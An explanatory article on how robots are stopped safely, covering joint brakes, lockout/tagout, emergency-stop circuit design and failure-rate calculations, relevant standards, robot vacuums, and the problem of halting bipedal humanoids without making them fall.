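The Meca500 weighs less than 5 kilograms and has brakes only on the three joints nearest its base. When the robot loses power, these joints lock and the three wrist joints can move freely. Mecademic presents this as an advantage, because a loose wrist is less likely to pin somebody's hand. But the tool can slowly sink, and a needle or soldering iron may injure a person who thinks the robot has stopped. Even the braked joints can creep downwards if someone leaves the arm stretched out horizontally with a full load.

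Niryo's small Ned2 arm has no brakes. Niryo's *Safety instructions* say the arm is light enough not to need them, but warn that it can drop when someone cuts the power or presses the emergency stop. The fall is cushioned, but users should keep their hands away and move the arm to its home position before switching it off.

A joint that moves only sideways needs no brake to hold it up, because gravity does not turn it. The E2C, for example, is a SCARA, an arm whose main joints swing horizontally while a shaft moves the tool up and down. *Emergency Movement Without Drive Power*, a page from its manual, shows a brake on the vertical joint. A person can push the other joints by hand.

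Brakes also wear out. DGUV's *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021), guidance from the German statutory accident insurers, says that the brake inside the motor is usually the only thing holding a raised axis, and that wear or oil can weaken it. A weak brake may go unnoticed while the motor is carrying the load. *Manipulator collapses on power down*, from the manual for ABB's CRB 15000, describes an arm that works correctly with its motors on but drops under its own weight as soon as they are off. *Safe troubleshooting*, another ABB manual page, says that a large robot's falling arm can kill a person standing underneath.

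So the brake fails just when someone cuts the power to make the robot safe. DGUV recommends automatic brake tests at least once every eight hours or every shift where people reach under a raised axis, and a second, independent safeguard where they regularly work beneath one.

### Why brakes need a release

If a robot has pinned someone to a table, cutting its power stops it from pushing harder, but the brakes that hold its arm up may also keep the person trapped. Schneider Electric's *Residual Risks* therefore requires a way to release the brakes so that one person can move the robot by hand.

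Releasing a robot's brakes can make the arm's weight press harder on a trapped person. *Emergency release of the robot's arm*, from an ABB manual, describes the release buttons on the robot and warns rescuers to check for this danger before using them. Larger models may need an overhead crane. Hyundai Robotics' *Movement without drive power* advises supporting the axis before releasing it.

The gears slow the fall somewhat. A joint with a 100:1 gearbox can turn only if its motor spins a hundred times as fast, and Doosan Robotics says its released joints sag slowly for this reason. This may not be true of every arm. Epson's *Precautions for Automatic Operation* warns that a six-axis arm falls under its own weight while someone holds down the release switch, and that releasing several brakes together can make it move in an unexpected direction.

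Some brake releases need electricity. The Meca500's brakes open only when its motors have power and the robot is deactivated, so a rescuer cannot use the release after unplugging the robot. Mecademic acknowledges that this does not meet the current international standard for industrial robots, although a person can overpower such a small arm by pushing it. Universal Robots designs its arms to be moved by force. Its *Movement Without Drive Power* explains that each joint brake contains a friction clutch, which slips when somebody pushes or pulls the arm hard enough.

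### Energy that remains in the machine

Energy stored in charged capacitors or raised arms can still cause movement or injury after the supply is off. A raised load often stores far more energy than the electronics do. A 200-kilogram part two metres above the floor has about 3,900 joules, more than twenty times as much as the capacitor in the earlier example, and would hit the floor at over 6 metres per second if it fell.

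Some large arms use springs to balance their own weight, and ABB warns that dismantling such an arm may suddenly release the springs' stored energy. Air lines stay under pressure after the compressor stops. Grippers typically use air at 80 to 90 pounds per square inch, about six times atmospheric pressure, according to *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a technical manual from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. A few robots use hydraulic fluid, and their arms can drop if a fluid line bursts.

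Turning off an ABB robot's main switch may leave some units inside its cabinet live, because they can take power from an external source.

In its *OSH Technical Reference* (1993), the US Department of Energy's Office of Environment, Safety, and Health asked for robot installations to have a way to control the release of stored energy and a separate way to shut off the power from outside the robot's reach.

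### Lockout/tagout

A technician reaching into a machine needs to know that it is off and will stay off. The usual method is lockout/tagout. The worker disconnects the machine from its energy supply, locks the switch so that nobody can turn it back on, and attaches a tag with their name, as the Association for Advancing Automation's *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* explains.

In the United States this has been a legal duty since the regulator issued OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989). The current text, OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, sets out six steps that workers must follow in order:

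1. Find out what kinds of energy the machine uses, how much there is and how to control it.
2. Shut the machine down in an orderly way, so that the stop itself creates no new danger.
3. Isolate it from every energy source.
4. Put a lock or a tag on each isolating device.
5. Release, disconnect or restrain any stored energy.
6. Check that the isolation has worked before starting the job.

For an arm holding a heavy load, the fifth step could mean lowering the load to the floor or propping it up, venting the air lines and waiting for the capacitors to discharge. If energy could build up again, the worker has to keep checking for it until the job is finished.

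OSHA defines an isolating device as something that physically prevents the flow of energy, such as a disconnect switch, a circuit breaker or a valve. The definition excludes push buttons and selector switches. Pressing an emergency stop therefore doesn't count as isolation, even if it removes all power from the motors, because the button acts through a control circuit and another person can reset it.

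OSHA's technical manual describes an accident in which a maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch, and the arm struck the worker's hand. OSHA lists missing or badly applied lockout among the possible causes.

Locks are better than tags for the same reason. A tag is only a warning, and OSHA requires employers to teach workers that tags can create a false sense of security. Employers must use a lock on any machine that can take one, unless they can show that tags protect people equally well. Normally only the worker who put a lock on may remove it. When a team works on one machine, each member adds a personal lock, so the machine cannot start until everyone has finished.

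These rules cover servicing and maintenance, but mostly not normal production. They allow for jobs that need power, such as testing a joint after a repair. Workers clear away their tools, move everyone out of the way, remove the locks and run the test, then isolate the machine again before they continue.

Equipment with a cord and plug is exempt if unplugging it controls the hazard and the person doing the work keeps the plug under their exclusive control. The exemption doesn't cover a robot with a battery, because unplugging the charger leaves the robot powered. A technician has to disconnect the battery, or both batteries on a Walker S2.

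## How does an emergency stop work?

An emergency stop is usually the quickest way for someone standing nearby to take away an industrial arm's ability to move, but it does not isolate the robot well enough for repair work. Engineers design the circuit behind the red button so that a single fault in it should either have no effect or stop the robot.

### One press of the button

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a car door to a welding fixture when an operator sees a colleague inside the fence and hits the emergency stop button.

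An emergency stop button has two electrical contacts under its red cap, each in its own circuit. Both circuits carry a small current while the robot works, and pressing the cap opens them. A loose wire also opens a circuit, so it has the same effect as a press. If pressing the cap closed a circuit instead, a loose wire could disable the button without anyone noticing. A rigid link connects the cap to the contacts, so a press can force them open even if they have welded shut.

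Both circuits lead to a safety relay, which is a small unit with fixed logic, or to a safety PLC on larger installations. This unit compares the two circuits. If they open almost together, it registers a press and stops the arm. If only one opens, a contact or wire has probably failed, so the unit stops the arm and blocks a restart until someone repairs the fault.

A crushed cable is harder to detect because its wires may touch, letting current from one channel keep the other energized. Siemens' *SIRIUS Safety Integrated Application Manual* (2014) warns that without a check for such cross-circuits, a two-channel emergency stop might not trip even though only one contact is faulty. Many safety relays check for them by sending different test pulses down the two channels.

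In many cabinets the relay then cuts the power with two contactors, which are heavy electrically operated switches wired one after the other in the supply to the drives. A coil holds each contactor closed, and a spring opens it when the relay cuts the coil's current. If one has welded shut, the other still breaks the supply. Small auxiliary contacts move with the main ones and show whether both contactors have opened. Siemens calls the circuit through these auxiliary contacts the feedback circuit, and the relay cannot switch the robot back on until that circuit is closed.

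Newer drives often use Safe Torque Off instead. An alternating-current motor keeps turning only if the drive switches its power transistors on and off in a precise, repeating pattern. Safe Torque Off blocks the signals that produce this pattern. The drive's capacitors stay charged, which lets the arm restart quickly but also means Safe Torque Off doesn't protect against electric shock.

Even with Safe Torque Off active, a motor can jerk if two transistors short-circuit at once in certain combinations. The largest possible movement is 180 degrees divided by the number of magnetic pole pairs in the rotor. A motor with four pole pairs could turn by up to 45 degrees, which would move a joint behind a 100:1 gearbox by less than half a degree.

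Meanwhile the holding brakes clamp the joints. The electronics account for very little of the total stopping time. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a test cell the team built at Siemens, where the input module took 4 to 10 milliseconds to register a signal and the safety PLC ran its program once every 15 to 40 milliseconds. At the slow end, these delays add up to 50 milliseconds. A tool moving at 2 metres per second travels 10 centimetres in that time, before anything starts to slow it.

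The button stays down once pressed. To restart the arm, someone has to release the button by turning or pulling it, reset the safety circuit and then give a separate start command. Siemens rules out automatic starts for emergency stop devices. The colleague may still be inside the fence, so a passer-by who releases the button should not be able to set the arm moving.

### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories.

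| Stop category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once | A joint's encoder fails, so the drive cannot brake under control, and the contactors open |
| 1 | The motors brake the arm, then the power goes off | An operator presses the emergency stop while a large arm is swinging an engine block |
| 2 | The motors brake the arm and keep their power | A worker steps through a light curtain to load a part, and the arm waits |

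A category 0 stop depends on the fewest components, but it is hard on the brakes. In a category 1 stop, the arm can stay on its programmed path while it slows down, so it is less likely to hit a fixture or throw its load. *Safety application examples*, from the documentation for an ABB safety controller, describes a category 1 stop in which pressing the switch or interrupting a light beam starts the braking, and the safety program monitors whether the drive comes to rest within a preset time.

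Category 2 suits short, frequent interruptions because the arm can resume immediately. But the motors stay powered, so a safety function has to monitor the arm and cut the power if it starts to move. ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard, allows only categories 0 and 1, so pressing the red button on an industrial arm should always end with the motors unable to produce torque.

### Independence from the main program

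An emergency stop has its own wiring, logic and switches because the robot's controller may be the source of the danger. The controller may have crashed, or it may be working normally but running the wrong program. If the button only sent a signal to the controller, the fault that caused the danger could also prevent the stop. In a category 0 stop, the controller plays no part in removing the power.

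In a category 1 stop, the controller often does the braking, but the safety device runs its own timer and removes the power when the time is up, whether or not the arm has slowed. If the controller freezes, the result is a delayed category 0 stop. With a half-second delay, an arm that kept moving at 2 metres per second would travel another metre before losing power. Some drives reduce this risk by monitoring the speed during braking and cutting the power early if the arm does not slow as planned.

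An emergency stop can contain software. In the 1990s, IEC 60204-1 required a category 0 emergency stop to use hardwired electromechanical parts and prohibited it from depending on electronic logic or a network. Later editions dropped this restriction, and certified safety PLCs are now ordinary factory equipment. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the European Union's new machinery law, lists software that ensures safety functions as a safety component, alongside emergency stop devices.

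A safety PLC typically calculates each result twice, by separate processors or different methods, and switches its outputs off if the results disagree. It also tests its memory while running. Engineers assemble the safety program largely from ready-made blocks, such as the two-channel emergency stop block in PLCnext's *Additional application examples*. According to PLCnext, the block alone does not achieve the safety level an application needs; that level also depends on the input and output devices.

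The stop signal can travel over an ordinary network, even an unreliable one, if the receiver can detect communication failures. In PROFIsafe, a widely used safety protocol, every message carries a sequence number and a checksum, and the receiver has a watchdog timer that detects late messages. If a message arrives damaged, out of order or too late, the receiver triggers the stop itself. Ding and colleagues used PROFIsafe over a wireless link where messages normally took 30 to 39 milliseconds, and the watchdog allowed up to 192 milliseconds before it triggered the stop. A shorter limit would have stopped the robot sooner after a lost connection, but poor reception would then have caused more unnecessary stops.

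### Redundancy, diagnostics and common causes

The two contacts, two channels and two contactors provide redundancy, which means giving the same job to more than one component. Redundancy does little good unless somebody finds out when one component has failed. If one contactor welds shut, the other still cuts the power, so the fault can stay hidden until the second also welds and the button stops working. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself.

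A small calculation shows the value of diagnostics. Suppose each of two channels fails dangerously at a rate λ of one in a million hours, and a test every T hours reveals any failed channel. If the failures are independent, both channels will fail between the same two tests at a rate of about

λ² × T

The calculated failure rate is 8.8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour with a test once a year (every 8,760 hours) and 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour with a daily test.

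But the failures may not be independent. Heat, a voltage surge or a bad batch of parts can disable both channels together, which engineers call common-cause failure. If a fraction β of all dangerous failures has a common cause, the pair fails for this reason at a rate of

β × λ

With β at 10 percent, both channels fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is about eleven times the rate for independent failures with yearly tests, and more than 4,000 times the rate with daily tests. Testing more often hardly helps against a surge that destroys both channels at once. Protecting both channels from surges helps more, as does making them less alike, for example by running their cables along separate routes and choosing different components. Under ISO 13849-1, the main standard for safety-related control systems, such measures earn points, and a redundant design needs at least 65 out of 100.

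ISO 13849-1 uses the probability that a safety function will fail dangerously in any given hour, or PFHD. This probability depends on the function's architecture, the expected life of its parts, how well its diagnostics detect faults, and its resistance to failures in which a single cause disables several parts. The standard then assigns the function a performance level from a (lowest) to e (highest).

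| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to one failure in continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | Below 10⁻⁷ | More than 1,140 years |

### A worked example

Siemens publishes a reference circuit for an emergency stop with a safety PLC, and Ding and colleagues reproduce its figures. The circuit has a button with two contacts, a safety PLC with input and output modules, and two monitored contactors that cut the power in a category 0 stop. The figures follow both ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, a parallel standard with its own method.

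| Part of the circuit | PFHD under ISO 13849-1 | PFHD under IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| Button and contacts | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Safety PLC and modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Sum | 7.36 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

The stop fails if any one of its parts fails, so the parts' failure rates add up. A rate of 7.36 × 10⁻⁹ per hour means one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours, or roughly 15,500 years of continuous operation. This rate is less than a tenth of the limit for level e.

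The figure of 15,500 years makes more sense for a large population of circuits, since no single button will last that long. Among 15,500 such circuits, each in its normal service life, about one a year would fail dangerously. Over 20 years, a single circuit has roughly a 1 in 780 chance of failing this way. The failure can lead to injury only if someone needs the button before the fault is discovered.

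The two standards give different results for which part is weakest. Under ISO 13849-1, the safety PLC and its modules contribute 68 percent of the total. Under IEC 62061, the contactors contribute 59 percent, and the average time to a failure drops to about 9,200 years. The circuit is the same, so the difference comes from the methods and their assumptions. The results are good evidence that this type of circuit is very reliable, but they are too imprecise to support a second significant digit.

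How often the contactors switch also affects the result. Their makers state a B10D value, the number of operations after which 10 percent of a sample will have failed dangerously. The mean time to a dangerous failure, in years, is

MTTFD = B10D / (0.1 × n)

where n is the number of operations per year. A contactor with a B10D of one million that switches once an hour has an MTTFD of about 1,140 years. If it switches once a minute, because a light curtain uses it in every work cycle, the figure is 19 years.

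All these figures cover only random hardware failures, in which parts wear out or break. They do not cover an electrician wiring both channels to the same terminal, or a worn holding brake that lets the arm sag after the contactors have cut the power. Most importantly, they do not cover tampering. Someone who bypasses the button to avoid nuisance stops can deliberately disable both channels, and an attacker who alters the safety program might do the same. No failure rate measures how often people will do this, so a circuit with a PFHD of 7.36 × 10⁻⁹ could still be easy to sabotage.

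### What the standards require

ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1 apply to machines in general. Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop must work at all times and override every other function in every operating mode. Its button must be red, and any background behind it must be yellow. The button must latch when pressed, and releasing it must not restart the machine. The minimum performance level is c, though the risk assessment often requires a higher one. The red button on an unplugged handheld unit looks exactly like a working one, so the standard also requires makers to prevent this confusion, for instance with a button that lights up only when it is active.

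A new edition of the robot standard, ISO 10218, appeared in February 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot as the maker delivers it, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished cell, including its fences, grippers and neighbouring machines. Both parts treat the emergency stop, the protective stop and the normal stop separately. Part 1 also sets a mandatory method for measuring stopping time and distance. A cell designer needs these measurements to decide how far away a fence or light curtain must be.

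The new edition divides robots into two classes with different functional safety requirements and includes a force test for the lower class. It also covers cybersecurity, which the 2011 edition left out, but only where it affects safety. Part 2 covers the "span of control" of an emergency stop, meaning which machines each button stops. This matters in a cell with three arms and a conveyor, where a worker in a hurry may assume that the nearest button stops everything.

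### Why an emergency stop is only a backup

An emergency stop does nothing until a person notices the danger, reaches the button and presses it. If this takes one second, a tool moving at 2 metres per second travels 2 metres before the circuit receives a signal. The person in danger may also be unable to reach the button. Lowering the circuit's probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFHD) would not solve either problem.

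A protective stop removes the person from the chain, which allows engineers to calculate a safe distance in advance. ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance between a light curtain and the hazard as

S = K × T + C

where K is the speed at which someone approaches, T is the time from the interruption of the beam to standstill, and C allows for how far a hand can reach through before the curtain reacts. Ding and colleagues give 1,600 millimetres per second as K for a walking person and 8 × (d − 14) millimetres as C, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. If the arm needs half a second to stop and d is 30, then S is 1,600 × 0.5 + 128, or 928 millimetres. A curtain at that distance stops the arm before a walking person can reach it, even if nobody is paying attention.

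Emergency stops are for dangers the designers did not foresee, such as a load that starts to slip or a worker who has climbed over the fence. European Union law requires them to back up other safeguards, not replace them.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It binds manufacturers in all member states without the separate national laws that a directive requires.

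Its rules on stopping largely continue the old ones. A machine needs a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, and after a normal stop it must cut the energy supply to its actuators. If the work requires the power to stay on, as in a category 2 stop, the machine must monitor and maintain the standstill. Most machines also need at least one emergency stop, which must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". That condition matters for walking robots, as does the exception for machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

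Under the 2006 directive, a power failure must not create a hazard. The regulation extends this rule to failures of the communication network. Neither failure may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received a stop command, or make it drop what it is holding.

The bigger change is protection against corruption, meaning unauthorised or accidental changes to software, data or hardware. Manufacturers must identify the software and data that are critical for safety and protect them adequately. The machine must be able to show at any time which safety software it is running, and it must collect evidence of any intervention in that software, legitimate or not. Control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" where the risks make this necessary. The control systems must keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years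 after each upload.

These duties address the tampering that PFHD leaves out, but they set no number comparable to a performance level. "Adequately" and "reasonably foreseeable" leave a lot to technical standards and the manufacturer's judgement. The evidence the machine collects would not stop the arm during an attack, but it would help investigators afterwards and might deter an employee who wants to bypass a safeguard.

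In *Joint industry position*, manufacturers' groups ask the European Commission to postpone the cybersecurity requirements to 11 December 2027, when the EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes full effect. Parliament and member states amended related rules in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Machinery Regulation still takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a summary of the changes by the French occupational safety body EUROGIP. But the Omnibus provides for the Commission to amend the regulation's safety requirements to reflect those of the EU's AI Act, so the text may soon change.

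Robot arms that manufacturers put on the market under the old directive can remain in use. Industrial robots often work for more than a decade, so well into the 2030s many factories will still have machines that predate the corruption rules.

### What a robot vacuum's off button disconnects

Almost none of this applies to a robot vacuum. ISO 10218 does not cover consumer products or service robots in places open to the public. Robot vacuums usually fall under IEC 60335, the safety standard for household appliances, which has a separate part, 60335-2-2, for vacuum cleaners. It deals mostly with electric shock, overheating, fire and moving parts. It requires an appliance that moves while it works to have an accessible switch that controls the motor, but it does not require a latching emergency stop with two channels.

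The Machinery Regulation also excludes household appliances if they come under the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment. A vacuum with Wi-Fi counts as radio equipment. A battery model without a radio might still count as machinery, because the low-voltage directive covers direct-current equipment only at 75 volts or more, and these vacuums run on far less.

Designs vary and makers rarely publish their circuits, but on a typical cleaning robot, the button on top sends a signal to the processor instead of directly disconnecting anything. The processor pauses the motors after a short press and shuts the robot down after a long one. While the robot is paused, its battery still powers the circuit board and the Wi-Fi, so a phone app or a cleaning schedule may start it again. Even after a shutdown, a small part of the electronics usually stays powered to detect the next press.

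The button on a robot vacuum stops it through software, even though it looks like a switch. If the processor has crashed, a press may have no effect, although some models have a separate circuit that forces a reset after a long press. That risk would be unacceptable on a factory arm, but an owner can pick up a vacuum. Some models also have a slide switch on the side or underneath that disconnects the battery from the main board. On a model without one, the owner has to take out the battery to be certain that the robot stays off.

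## Why is cutting the power dangerous in a walking robot?

Without power, a robot vacuum sits on the floor and a factory arm's brakes hold its joints in place. A biped (a two-legged walking robot) stays upright only while its software keeps adjusting the torque in its legs. If someone cuts its power, it falls, possibly onto the person who wanted to stop it. Bipeds are therefore the clearest case in which stopping a robot safely depends on software as well as hardware.

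### How a biped falls

A standing robot's motors keep its knees and ankles from buckling under its weight. When the power is cut, the knees fold. The centre of mass of Unitree's small G1 humanoid is perhaps 70 centimetres above the floor, and in free fall it would drop 60 centimetres in 0.35 seconds. Friction in the joints slows the drop somewhat, but a bystander would barely have time to react.

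Brakes on every joint would not solve the problem. They would turn the robot into a statue, and a statue on small feet tips over easily. If the feet reach 10 centimetres in front of the centre of mass, the robot topples once it leans forward by more than about 8 degrees. In mid-stride it may already be past that point when the brakes close. The top of a rigid, evenly built body of height L hits the ground at

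v = √(3 × g × L)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². For a robot 1.8 metres tall, this is about 7.3 metres per second.

Some humanoid robots now weigh nearly 90 kilograms. A safety engineer told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you". Manufacturers interviewed for the report knew of no humanoid that had seriously injured or killed anyone, despite mishaps such as one dancing out of control in a restaurant. This is only mildly reassuring, because few large humanoids work close to people yet.

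The German research institute Fraunhofer IPA lists an empty battery among the causes of falls in its 2025 safety guide, *Leitfaden Sicherheit Humanoider Roboter*. It measured the force of collisions with a 35-kilogram G1 humanoid, but not the force of falls. When the robot walked into a sensor at about 1 metre per second, the average peak force reached 530 newtons in one position. The pain threshold in ISO 10218 is 220 newtons for the abdomen and 440 for the thigh. The institute expects lighter collisions with a G1 to cause reversible injuries but warns that larger humanoids could cause permanent ones.

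Going limp is also bad for the robot. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared several ways for a G1 to fall, and going limp (zero torque) produced the highest accelerations and joint forces.

### The fail-passive gap

A machine is fail-passive if it needs neither energy nor computation to stay safe once its power is off. The standards for emergency stops assume that every machine is fail-passive. A biped instead has an active safe state, because it has to keep working to stay balanced. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this mismatch between the standards and the robot the fail-passive gap.

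An active safe state lasts only as long as the battery, sensors, joints and balancing software all work. Even in this state, a standing biped may have to take a step to stay upright if someone bumps into it, and it could step on the person's foot. The safety function that cuts power to a waiting factory arm if the arm moves would make a biped fall.

Braking a factory arm more sharply shortens its stopping distance but is harder on the brakes. A biped that brakes too sharply can lose its balance, so it has to stop as fast as it can without upsetting its balance more than its controller can correct.

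It is also unclear which stop category applies. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their robot's balanced halt to category 1. But the robot keeps its power while it stands, as in a category 2 stop, which the emergency stop standard doesn't allow.

### The Siemens work cell

Ding and colleagues surrounded a G1 with ordinary certified safety equipment to find out where certification fails. The robot carried a one-inch cube between two stations along a conveyor, in a 3 by 1.5 metre workspace. The conveyor closed off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain guarded the open side.

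When someone crosses the curtain or presses the emergency stop, a certified input module passes the signal to a safety PLC, which sends a stop message to the robot by radio. A software PLC on the robot's Linux computer receives the message and sends Unitree's walking software a command to halt and stand. The system has no contactors to cut the power, and neither the Linux computer nor the walking software has a safety rating.

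Engineers can assess everything up to the radio message with the usual methods. The Siemens reference circuit ends in a pair of contactors with a known failure rate, but this chain ends in the robot's own reaction, and nobody knows how often that fails dangerously. The whole chain therefore has no PFHD (probability of dangerous failure per hour). Putting a standard industrial interface on the robot narrowed the problem to the handover between that interface and the balancing software, but didn't solve it.

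The timing figures divide at the same place.

| Stage | Time | Source of the figure | Part of the certifiable chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms | Data sheet | Yes |
| Input module registers the signal | 4–10 ms | Configuration | Yes |
| Safety PLC runs its program | 15–40 ms | Measurement | Yes |
| Stop message crosses the radio link | 30–39 ms, or up to 192 ms before the watchdog acts | Measurement; configuration | Yes |
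| Robot receives the message | 5–20 ms | Measurement | No |
| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms | Video measurement | No |

With the largest measured radio delay, the total is 1.12 seconds. The robot's own reaction accounts for 1.02 seconds of that, or 91 percent.

The team also tested communication failures by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, disconnecting its wired link and halting the safety PLC, three times each. In all 12 trials the G1 came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without falling. The longest time is slightly more than 1.19 seconds, the sum of the watchdog limit and the longest measured stop, although Ding and colleagues describe the results as matching their timing budget.

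Twelve successful stops are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about rare failures. If the robot had a 22 percent chance of falling at each stop, it would still complete 12 stops without a fall about one time in twenty. A dozen trials cannot confirm a failure rate as low as those of certified emergency stops.

The test plan also included people crossing the curtain or pressing the button while the robot walked or handled the cube, but the team published no success rates for those stops. They left the number of false alarms, the effect of lost data packets and the stopping distance at different speeds to a later study. They tested only one small robot on one simple task, so the results may not apply to a 90-kilogram humanoid carrying a heavy box.

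### How far away people must stay

The formula for protective stops, S = K × T + C, also gives the distance needed between the light curtain and this robot. K is again 1,600 millimetres per second, and with the largest measured delays the stopping time T is 1.12 seconds, so

K × T = 1,600 × 1.12 ≈ 1,790 mm

If the stop message is lost and the robot stops only when the 192-millisecond watchdog limit expires, T is about 1.27 seconds and the product about 2,040 millimetres. The light curtain from the earlier factory-arm example adds 128 millimetres for C, for a total distance of roughly 2.2 metres. The arm needed less than half that distance because it stopped in half a second.

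Based on the longest communication trial, the distance could be slightly larger. If the link failed just as the safety PLC sent its message, the 61 milliseconds already spent on detection and processing would be added to the 1.3 seconds, making the distance about 2.18 metres before adding C.

A humanoid may also be walking towards the curtain. China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027, suggest a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). At that speed, a robot would cover about 14 centimetres in the 0.27 seconds before it starts to brake, and another 25 centimetres if it then slowed evenly over one second. The curtain would have to stand about 2.6 metres away in total, in a workspace only 3 metres long. Ding and colleagues limit this extra distance by restricting the robot's route and speed.

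These calculations are only as reliable as the one-second stopping time they use. A biped's stopping time depends on its stride, whereas the contactor that cuts power to an arm opens in about the same time whatever the arm is doing.

### Stopping in mid-step

A robot with both feet on the ground has a wide base and can slow down quickly. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually can't freeze. It has to finish the step and put the foot down where it can catch its own momentum. Engineers call this place the capture point. In a simple model that treats the robot as a mass on a weightless leg, it lies ahead of the centre of mass by

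x = v × √(h / g)

where v is the forward speed and h the height of the centre of mass. With h at 0.7 metres, the distance is 13 centimetres at 0.5 metres per second and 27 centimetres at 1 metre per second. Even the slower robot must take a step if its feet reach only 10 centimetres ahead. At 3 metres per second the capture point is 80 centimetres away, a very long stride for a robot 1.32 metres tall, so it would need several steps.

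A command that arrives just after a foot has left the floor therefore takes longest to carry out. Safety engineers have to use this time for T, because an intruder may arrive at any point in the robot's stride.

### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

Some states leave a biped no way to stop upright. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, tried to recognise them in advance. They gave a G1 a fixed stopping controller that brings it to a stand with both feet on the ground and its arms in a set position. For any state x of the robot, they define

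V(x) = probability that the robot reaches this stand in time, without falling, hitting anything or exceeding a joint limit on the way

A state counts as safely stoppable if V(x) is at least a chosen threshold. Whether a state meets the threshold depends on the stopping controller, so a better controller would make more states stoppable.

Nobody can calculate V(x) exactly for a machine with 29 joints, and testing it on a real robot would mean many crashes, so the researchers recorded states while the robot picked up an object, carried it and put it down. They loaded each state into a simulator, triggered a stop and labelled the state safe or unsafe based on the result. They then trained a neural network to predict the label from the state.

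Most states are easy to classify, so the team repeatedly looked for the kinds of state the network misclassified and sampled those more densely. With about 7,300 labelled states, the monitor correctly classified 94.3 percent of safe states and 87.9 percent of unsafe ones in simulation. Uniform sampling needed about 12,600 states for similar results.

The team could make the monitor more cautious, but it then raised more false alarms. In a separate simulated test, the monitor at one setting caught 99.38 percent of unsafe states but recognised only 62 percent of safe ones. At a more balanced setting, it recognised about 94 percent of each.

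Raising the floor friction in the simulator beyond the range used in training reduced the share of unsafe states that the monitor caught from 88.8 to 74.7 percent. A sliding foot absorbs some of a robot's momentum, but if the foot grips, the body can tip over it.

On five new runs recorded with a real G1, the monitor recognised 94.1 percent of unsafe states and raised false alarms on 30.0 percent of safe ones. The labels again came from simulated stops that began in the recorded states, so the test showed that the monitor could handle data from a real robot but did not check its predictions against real crashes. Most unsafe stops in the simulated evaluation did not involve a fall. Typically, the legs stood still while the upper body hit something on its way to the standing pose. Risk peaked while the robot was picking up or putting down its load, and steady walking was comparatively safe.

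Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, added a fallback for when a stop looks hopeless. One of their networks estimates the chance of stopping upright, and another calculates a danger value from the robot's height, tilt and speed. If both estimates have been favourable over the last few control steps, the robot tries to stop on its feet. Otherwise its joints switch to damping, in which each motor resists movement, and it falls more slowly.

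The system was trained on walking, and its stopping controller was then tested in simulation from 179,650 states taken from recordings of human movement. It stopped upright in 96.4 percent of cases. The success rate stayed above 94 percent at speeds below 2 metres per second, and the limit of recovery was around 2 to 3 metres per second.

The decision rule approved only 3.89 percent of the stops that would have failed, and 99.78 percent of the stops it approved succeeded. If both figures refer to the same 179,650 cases, the rule also rejected about a third of the stops that would have succeeded. A robot using the rule would sometimes fall when it could have stayed upright.

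### Why a learned probability is not a certificate

Sun and colleagues argue that catching more than 99 percent of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2, a safety integrity level roughly equivalent to performance level d. Three of them, all from Siemens, were also on the four-person team behind the work cell. Five months later, that team wrote that such a monitor gives probabilistic confidence and does not by itself support certification.

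The later view is more convincing. For a function in frequent use, SIL 2 allows at most 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Suppose that something stops the robot once an hour at a random moment, and that 30 percent of its states are unsafe, about the share in the training data. Even the most cautious setting would miss an unsafe state

0.3 × 0.0062 ≈ 0.0019

times per hour, nearly 2,000 times the limit. Not every miss would hurt someone, so the comparison is rough. A different scale, for functions needed no more than once a year, allows one failure in 100 demands at SIL 2. The 99 percent figure fits that scale better, but a monitor that runs all the time doesn't.

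A better score would still not be enough, because the error rate holds only for conditions like those in the test. Engineers can list and check the conditions that a contactor's failure rate assumes, but nobody can list every floor, load and push that a humanoid will meet. The friction result shows how much one change can matter. A certificate would also have to cover the computer that runs the monitor and how the system detects its own faults.

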